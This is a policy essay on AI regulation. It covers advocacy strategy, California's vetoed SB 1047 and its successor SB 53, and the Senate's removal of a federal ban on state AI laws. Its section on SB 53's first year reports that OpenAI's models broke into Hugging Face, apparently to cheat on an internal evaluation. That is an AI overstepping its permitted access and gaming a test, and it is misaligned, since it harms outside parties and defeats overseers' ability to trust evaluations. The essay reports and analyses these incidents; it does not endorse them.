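Work on both statutes in the table began before the press attention. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, although negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. California's governor signed the state's law in the same month Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, but the bill was introduced in January. Even Lieu's kill-switch bill probably predates Coxon's post, since Congress was in recess that week.

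The Bletchley summit and the 2026 task force are more likely to have resulted from press attention, because a prime minister or president can announce a summit or task force without a legislature. Passing a law takes much longer than the press usually stays interested, so advocates who want one need to have a bill ready when coverage starts.

Fading attention doesn't explain everything that lapsed. Trump might well have revoked Biden's order even if extinction had still been front-page news.

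### Whether advocates should want more attention

In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that advocates on AI should usually try to keep public attention off their issues. AI's effects spread through the economy in ways that are hard to trace, so voters can realize that AI is important without knowing what it is doing. Politicians then attach it to whatever they already campaign on. Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, comes to support a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, comes to criticize AI labs. Support for AI rules then depends more on inflation, unemployment and the national mood than on how dangerous the models are.

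This volatility is less of a problem for people who only want to stop a bill. Opponents of the federal ban on state AI laws ranged from artists in Nashville to people worried about extinction who appeared on Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. They could win by agreeing only that they disliked the ban, but to write a law they would have to agree on what it should require, and Leicht sees little sign that they do.

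Leicht thinks frontier safety rules need to be especially precise. A clumsy rule could, for example, lead companies to use their most powerful systems only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. He would prefer experts from industry and the safety movement to settle such rules quietly. For issues that will become prominent anyway, such as job losses, he advises preparing good proposals in advance. He admits that delaying the public's say troubles him, but argues that voters can judge the results at the next presidential election.

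Congress's response in September 2026 fits his description. In less than a week, members called for a kill switch, a pause, a ban, a committee and a special session, without settling on any of them.

Leicht also sets out the usual reply, that companies will spend heavily to avoid regulation and concede nothing until the public forces them to. He calls this a rational reaction. He directs part of his answer to the companies, which he thinks should compromise early because an angry public would eventually impose something worse. He also rejects the comparison to "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco, since the safety movement is now well funded. In 2026 the movement was well funded for election spending, but much less so for lobbying.

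The evidence on House votes supports the reply, because special-interest money was much more strongly linked to members' votes when the press was covering other things. Leicht's compromise also depends on the pressure he wants to avoid, because companies have a reason to bargain only if they expect public anger, and somebody has to keep that threat believable. Advocates could follow his advice when drafting a bill and still need a public campaign to get the companies to negotiate.

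### Whether to begin with extinction

Advocates who want a public campaign also disagree about whether it should open with extinction. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score.

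The scores are good evidence against using extinction to draw people to street protests or town halls, at least in Britain. But they don't show what people would demand once they came, and opponents of a data center may not care about the AI models inside it. Advocates who start with local harms are hoping that their supporters will later take up the larger cause, but supporters who feel misled about the advocates' purpose may leave.

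A narrow harm sometimes leads to a broad law. In Britain, public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen self-harm content online, helped build support for the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than such content. But the act regulates the platforms that provoked the anger, whereas a limit on data centers and a safety test for models have much less in common.

Legislators may respond differently from the public. The campaign group ControlAI has used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Hashim and Irwin report that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, made the same argument to voters in October 2026, calling for a ban on superintelligence and describing AI as "the existential crisis of our time".

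The argument puts others off. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same member supported creating a select committee on AI because it would save the member's staff from having to learn the subject.

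## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and its law of 2025

Talk of extinction puts some legislators off, so the sponsors of SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, told them they didn't have to believe AI could cause it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, told KQED that AI could cause more ordinary catastrophes, such as by helping hackers take down infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same author and the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

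### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors, which helped develop and promote it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies.

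The bill's first version called for developers to make a "positive safety determination". According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, this meant a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Critics doubted that anyone could honestly promise this about a new model. The final version called for reasonable care, a standard that American courts already apply in negligence cases.

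That version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, plus expensive modifications of them. Before training one, a developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

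Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

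Wiener had weakened the bill in August to win over critics, including Anthropic. He dropped a proposed agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate gave final approval 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate had passed a stronger version 32–1 in May, so opposition grew even though the bill had been weakened.

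### Scientists, actors and rival polls

In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio went further than the extinction statement by supporting a specific bill. They joined Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called SB 1047 the minimum that effective regulation would require. The staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already made a similar argument to legislators, describing basic risk assessments as "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry.

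In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged Newsom to sign the bill, even though several of those companies opposed it. Elon Musk also supported it, although his company, xAI, would have had to comply.

More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures also wrote to Newsom, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill. Newsom had just signed two bills the union had championed, which restricted digital copies of performers. The letter thanked him for those and argued that SB 1047 would protect everyone, not only artists. Hollywood brought publicity that no AI researcher could match, but its members already had the laws that most affected their pay, so they had less reason to antagonize Newsom over this one.

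Each side also had a poll. The AI Policy Institute found that support for the bill among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favor and 46% against.

The wording explains much of the difference. In July, the institute asked about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken proper precautions. CalChamber told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California. The institute's description was favorable but much closer to the bill, which would have applied to a startup only if it spent $100 million on training a model or at least $10 million on modifying a covered one. Still, CalChamber's poll suggested how far an advertising campaign might have cut support for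 the bill.

### The opponents' other assets

California's lobbying reports, like the federal ones, don't show how much an organization spent on each bill, so nobody can say exactly how much the companies spent against SB 1047 or how much its sponsors spent for it. Google and Meta, for example, were fighting several other California bills that year.

The opponents' public case relied heavily on the claim that AI safety was a job for the federal government. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that the bill was beyond repair and that a national approach would avoid conflicting state rules. It also cited companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules too. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, written by a supporter of the bill, asked whether OpenAI would back an identical bill in Congress and suspected that it would not. This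 was a fair test, because Congress was not close to passing such a bill and the companies risked little by saying they preferred one.

Some of the bill's most effective opponents were people legislators didn't see as industry lobbyists. Eight California Democrats in the US House wrote to Newsom asking for a veto. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls this unusual for a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Their opposition let Newsom veto a Democratic bill without appearing to side with Republicans.

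Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped start the modern AI boom, argued that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers. She reasoned that companies would stop releasing models that others could modify if they feared liability for what strangers did with the modified versions. Andreessen Horowitz, which fought the bill, had funded a startup Li founded, but she had earned her scientific reputation long before. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, also opposed the bill, so supporters could no longer present the dispute as one between scientists and businesses.

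About 140 startups signed a letter organized by Y Combinator, an investor in young companies. The bill would have regulated almost none of them, but many built their products on models from Meta and other large developers, so they could have been hurt if those developers became more cautious.

The bill also raised fears that California would lose its AI industry. The consultancy Encina Advisors (2024) warned, in an analysis hosted on a CalChamber website, that AI companies might find other American states attractive. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Few AI companies could afford to give up such a large market, so this was a strong reply to the threat of leaving, but companies could still gradually move new offices and jobs to other states.

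### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto in his message of September 29, 2024. The bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. It applied strict standards to those models even when someone used them for basic tasks. It also wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI systems were developing.

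Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out smaller developers, doesn't hold up well. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If leaving out smaller developers had been the decisive problem, SB 53 would have been worse than the bill he vetoed.

The second reason doesn't account for the purpose of SB 1047. A model that helps one user plan a vacation can help another design a weapon, so the danger depends on what the model can do as well as where someone deploys it. The complaint is a stronger objection to the bill's paperwork, which a developer would have had to complete regardless of how its customers used the model.

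The third reason was the most serious, because nobody had much experience testing models for catastrophic risks. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the industry's argument that the state should leave the subject to the federal government.

The veto message is also consistent with other explanations. Newsom opened it by claiming that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was thinking about the industry's presence in the state. Encina Advisors had used almost the same figure, from a *Forbes* list of promising private companies, but Newsom had cited an earlier version of that list in 2023, so the similarity doesn't show that CalChamber's material persuaded him. Twelve days before the veto, he had said publicly that the bill might have a chilling effect on AI development. California's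 budget also depends heavily on income tax from well-paid people, many of whom work in technology.

Newsom's own career may also have mattered. He could not run for governor again, so California voters had little chance to punish him for the veto. Even when 70% of Californians support a bill in a poll, a governor is under little pressure to sign it if hardly any of them will remember a veto. Many people also expected Newsom to run for president, which takes donors and allies across the country. No public evidence shows that these considerations decided the veto.

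SB 1047 had also passed without enough votes to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. It had enough senators but was six votes short in the Assembly, where 16 members had not voted. The legislature had already finished its regular work for the year and had not overridden a governor since around 1980. In practice, the governor alone could block a bill that 78 legislators had voted for. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that in Washington the administration's position mattered far more than either side's money.

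Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The same day, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### From the working group to SB 53

Newsom chose three people to lead the expert group: Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics; the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. The group's final report, in June 2025, said evidence was growing that AI could enable hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but must disclose how they do it, report incidents and protect employees who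 raise concerns.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January with only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On July 9 he added disclosure rules based on the group's report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, 37–0, in May, before it contained those rules. The final Senate vote in September was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. In the Assembly, 59 members voted in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Unlike SB 1047, the new bill had the votes of two-thirds of both chambers.

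The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists unions, the state Democratic Party and the University of California among the bill's supporters. The eight listed opponents were all business and trade associations. No AI company appeared on the list under its own name, though some worked against the bill. OpenAI lobbied against it, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes.

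The bill lost several provisions late in the process. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened it. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030. Another version would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. The final text only has the state's technology department recommend such changes to the legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who could use the new whistleblower protections.

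Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Rejecting a bill based on his own experts' advice would have been awkward for him.

### Comparing the two texts

The table sets SB 1047 as the legislature passed it beside the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
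| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Published, and good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Published; the company sets its own standards |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
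| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required; the company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Risks from a company's internal use | Assessment before any use beyond training and testing | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for handling safety risks |
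| Companies renting out computing power | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |

SB 53 dropped most of what made SB 1047 a safety standard. Under the vetoed bill, a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate. Under the law, a company with a weak plan complies as long as the plan covers the required topics and the company publishes it, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about it. The company can also change the plan, even to remove a commitment to stop development at a certain level of danger, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

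The surviving duties still have some value. Large developers had already published safety plans voluntarily, and SB 53's supporters called the new requirements minimal compared with what companies were doing. But a company that ignores its plan can now be fined even if nobody gets hurt, whereas SB 1047's larger percentage penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 may be easier to enforce in this one respect, because the attorney general can compare a company's conduct with its published words and doesn't have to prove in court what reasonable care would have meant.

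The maximum fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter companies much, though, and bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. Even for the smallest company subject to the main duties, with revenue just above $500 million, the fine is only about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The defeat of SB 1047 helped to produce the 2025 law. Without the bill, Newsom would have had no veto to explain and less reason to appoint the expert group. The bill's supporters had also persuaded him to say in writing that waiting for a catastrophe was unacceptable. The advocates' reputation and popularity were enough to get a law passed, but their opponents had more influence over what it required. The advocates won the provisions that companies could most easily accept and lost the ones that might have stopped a release.

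### The law's first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the wording of its plan was ambiguous. The law has companies write their own standards, and vague wording in those standards makes a violation harder to prove.

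The law faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Pho reports that California officials judged the incident to be below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

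SB 1047's broader definition covered a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack met that condition, but the case for a report within 72 hours would have been much stronger. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. A report alone would not have prevented the hack, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly anyway. Losing SB 1047's security requirements, which would have applied before training began, may have mattered more.

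In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted tougher cybersecurity and mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. One technology executive noted that OpenAI could afford this more easily than smaller competitors. That advantage may have been part of the reason for the request, but the hack had also made it hard for OpenAI to defend the existing rules.

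On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, again with OpenAI's support and over a software trade association's objections. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organizations and the other creates a state registry of auditors by 2029. The laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier companies to be audited. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. This partly answers the question that SB 1047's supporter had asked two years earlier, though OpenAI didn't endorse that bill's terms.

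Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed it for details of its security. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehavior by its models. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable", which could involve several laws besides SB 53. The work takes specialists, and before SB 53 passed, Bonta's department had estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost.

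Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. When the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 over the hack, it relied on California's older law against unauthorized computer access. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI's models from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

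*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for stronger rules later. Cuéllar helped write the report for the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic. It says that New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, and concludes that California still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The public has little of that evidence so far. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027.

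## The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 Congress nearly barred states from enforcing AI laws, which would have left SB 53 with little effect. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on such enforcement into their tax-and-spending bill, with support from the largest technology companies and the White House's technology advisers. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and eight days later Scott Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53. Catastrophic-risk groups worked hard to defeat the ban, but Republicans who cared about children, musicians and states' rights decided the outcome.

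### A ban in the tax bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. On May 11, 2025, Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put one into his committee's part of the budget bill, in a section on modernizing the federal government's computer systems (Tech Policy Press, 2025). It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", except laws that made AI easier to adopt and laws that also applied to other technologies. Three days later, the committee rejected an amendment to remove the ban (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*) and approved the text 30–24 on party lines.

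Guthrie wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Supporters also argued that complying with 50 sets of laws would slow American companies in their race with China. The ban was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks publicly backed it. Anthropic lobbied against it, which reportedly annoyed the White House, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* recounts.

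Congress has often replaced state rules with federal ones, but Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls it unprecedented to block state rules without replacing them. The ban would have given AI companies ten years without state AI rules, whether or not Congress wrote any of its own.

The budget bill suited the ban's supporters because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. It was also 940 pages long, and the White House wanted it by July 4. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in May and admitted on June 3 that she hadn't known the ban was in it. Culpepper's account of quiet politics fits the ban's passage through the House well, since some members who voted for it hadn't noticed it.

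### The Senate's budget rules

In exchange for the lower threshold, senators have to follow the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions that don't affect the budget or affect it only incidentally, as the Center for American Progress explains. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed this test, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program to extend broadband. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive BEAD funds. Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this approach, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

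The change backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents could now tell a senator with no interest in AI that rural internet access was at risk. A text released on June 25 was supposed to put only a new $500 million fund at risk. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a court would most likely read it as covering the whole $42.45 billion.

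### The last three days

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then the ban's loudest Republican critic. Tennessee is home to Nashville's music industry, and in 2024 it passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices. The deal shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on performers' voices and children's online safety, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

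At 9:55 that night Arnold and Bullock published *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary arguing that the condition probably canceled the exemption. The ELVIS Act targets AI almost exclusively, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a judge could easily call that disproportionate. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal on the grounds that it only named some of the laws the ban already exempted. Even if that reading was right, Blackburn had reason to worry, because companies could probably have sued to stop Tennessee from enforcing the ELVIS Act, and the state would have had to defend it in court.

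On Monday several advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, and a coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same argument publicly. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's show *War Room* to attack the deal. He later told Nguyen, for *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying that the ban could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". An hour later she filed an amendment to delete the ban.

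Her cosponsor was Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Cantwell had been warning against the ban for weeks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On June 18 she held an online discussion with Blackburn and their states' attorneys general. Earlier on Monday, Cantwell and another Democrat, Ed Markey, had proposed the same deletion, but Democrats could not pass it alone.

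Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined the 47 Democrats to make 50 votes for removing the ban, but an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine provided the 51st vote. News From The States also expected two more Republicans, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson, to oppose the ban, so there may have been enough votes without Blackburn. But the ban still appeared likely to survive on Monday morning, and her reversal probably influenced colleagues who had been willing to accept the compromise.

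The ban's supporters hoped that Trump would endorse it during the night. Davis had urged the president's staff to prevent this, and no endorsement came. At around 4 a.m. the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, says the one vote against removal came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was opposing all amendments on principle. Mowshowitz also accepts an account that Republican leaders arranged a lopsided vote to save face once they knew they would lose. The result therefore greatly overstates the opposition to the ban, since the Senate had been split roughly in half a few hours earlier.

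### What each opponent contributed

Only Republican votes were in doubt, so the most useful opponents of the ban were people Republican senators had to take seriously. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. As Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, they praised the bill and Trump's plans for AI but refused to give up their states' power to protect citizens. A senator could agree with them without seeming disloyal to the president.

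Forty attorneys general from both parties had warned Congress in May that the ban would affect hundreds of existing and pending state laws, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). They spoke with some authority, since they enforce many of those laws. State legislators could describe what they would lose. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years.

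Child-safety groups provided the examples that voters cared about most. In a May poll commissioned by one of them, Common Sense Media, nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed the ban (Public Citizen, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, 2026). Nashville's musicians gave Blackburn a specific law to defend. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that Congress was offering no federal safeguards to replace the state ones.

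Unions opposed the compromise too. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes the Writers Guild of America East, which told people to phone their senators, and a dockworkers' union that feared automation. Unions have the most influence with Democrats, who already opposed the ban, so the unions probably changed few votes that night.

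Bannon and Davis could mobilize Republican voters and reach Trump's staff. Republican aides and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the ban was defeated entirely because of the two men. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to abandon the deal.

### How much the catastrophic-risk groups mattered

Their main contribution was organization. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, helped build the coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators. According to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, it also helped gather 25,000 petitions and organized a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. Encode AI joined Demand Progress, a progressive group, in a campaign to track senators' votes. Demand Progress (2025) says it led a coalition of more than 140 organizations.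 These numbers come from the groups' own press releases, and the two coalitions of organizations may well have shared many members.

The safety groups' most valuable contribution may have been a legal analysis. The Institute for Law & AI, which Transformer counts among those groups, published it about ten hours before Davis phoned Bannon to say that the deal was worse than the original. Blackburn withdrew less than a day after the analysis came out. There is no public evidence that Davis or Blackburn relied on it, and Davis is a lawyer who could have found the problem himself. Still, opponents had a clear written argument ready when the Senate began work on Monday.

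Catastrophic risk, the danger that motivates these groups, was almost absent from the debate. Mowshowitz noticed hardly anyone mentioning it except the podcaster Joe Rogan. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, told Nguyen that events had "basically" unfolded as Davis and Bannon described. Blackburn had been willing to let the ban block state laws on catastrophic risk for five years, as long as children and musicians kept their protections.

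Transformer therefore judged the vote a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety, and thought a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. That seems likely, because although some governors would still have objected to losing power, Blackburn, the child-safety groups and the musicians would have had much less reason to oppose it. The catastrophic-risk groups helped a strong opposition act faster and with better information, but they would probably have lost on their own.

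### Why the side with less money won

This time the companies' opponents had the advantage of defending the status quo. They needed only four of the Senate's 53 Republicans to stop the ban. To pass a safety law, they would probably have needed 13, even with every Democrat in favor, as well as the support of the House and Trump. Republican leaders could also drop the ban without endangering the rest of the bill. Greene had threatened to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the ban, and the Republican majority there was small.

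As Leicht points out, the opponents also only had to agree to oppose the ban. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state that didn't inhibit innovation, while Encode had sponsored SB 1047 and the dockworkers wanted states to be free to restrict automation. They could hardly have written a law together, but the ban threatened something each of them wanted.

The ban drew such a large coalition of opponents because it was so broad. Cruz and Guthrie had threatened nearly every kind of state AI law at once, which united groups that rarely work together.

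The industry responded by putting more money into elections. On August 26, less than two months after the vote, companies and investors including Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf.

### Preemption without Congress

In November 2025 Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the defense bill that Congress passes every year (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A YouGov poll in Public Citizen's collection found that 57% of Americans opposed this and 19% favored it. Even Trump's voters opposed it, by 43% to 25%. The opponents again ranged from Bannon and Hawley to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to UnHerd (2025), and Congress left preemption out of the bill.

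The administration openly supported this attempt, so the coalition did not need the president to stay silent in order to win. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually lose when the administration pushes for change. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which made preemption easier to block than it had been in July.

On December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which needed no vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The order required the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money from BEAD, the program Cruz had tried to use.

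| Attempt | Approval it needed | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the tax bill, May–July 2025 | House, Senate majority, president | Senate removed it |
| Clause in the defense bill, late 2025 | House, 60 senators, president | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | President; courts must rule on any lawsuits | Still in effect, but no court ruling against a state AI law |
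| White House plan for a federal law, March 2026 | House, 60 senators, president | No law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, proposed July 2026 | The commission | Still a proposal |

The methods that had worked in July were useless against the order, because opponents had no senators to call and no amendment to support. The order also made a broad coalition less useful, because each state has to defend its own law.

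Still, an executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued within days that the president had no authority to do so. State laws normally stay in force until a court blocks them, so the states kept the status quo advantage. It was weaker than before, because the administration could make a law expensive to defend and hope the state would give in.

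Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI filed lawsuits over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, which is based mainly on notices to consumers, on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The old law mostly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it, so federal pressure was probably only part of the reason for the change. In California, by contrast, Newsom signed two more AI laws in September.

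The Federal Trade Commission's proposal relies on another legal theory, that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

The status quo advantage therefore explains the two victories in Congress much better than it explains what followed the order. It protected state laws from a vote, but it could not stop the administration from suing states or withholding money from them. Lawsuits and funding threats put the most pressure on states that already doubt their own laws or badly need the money.

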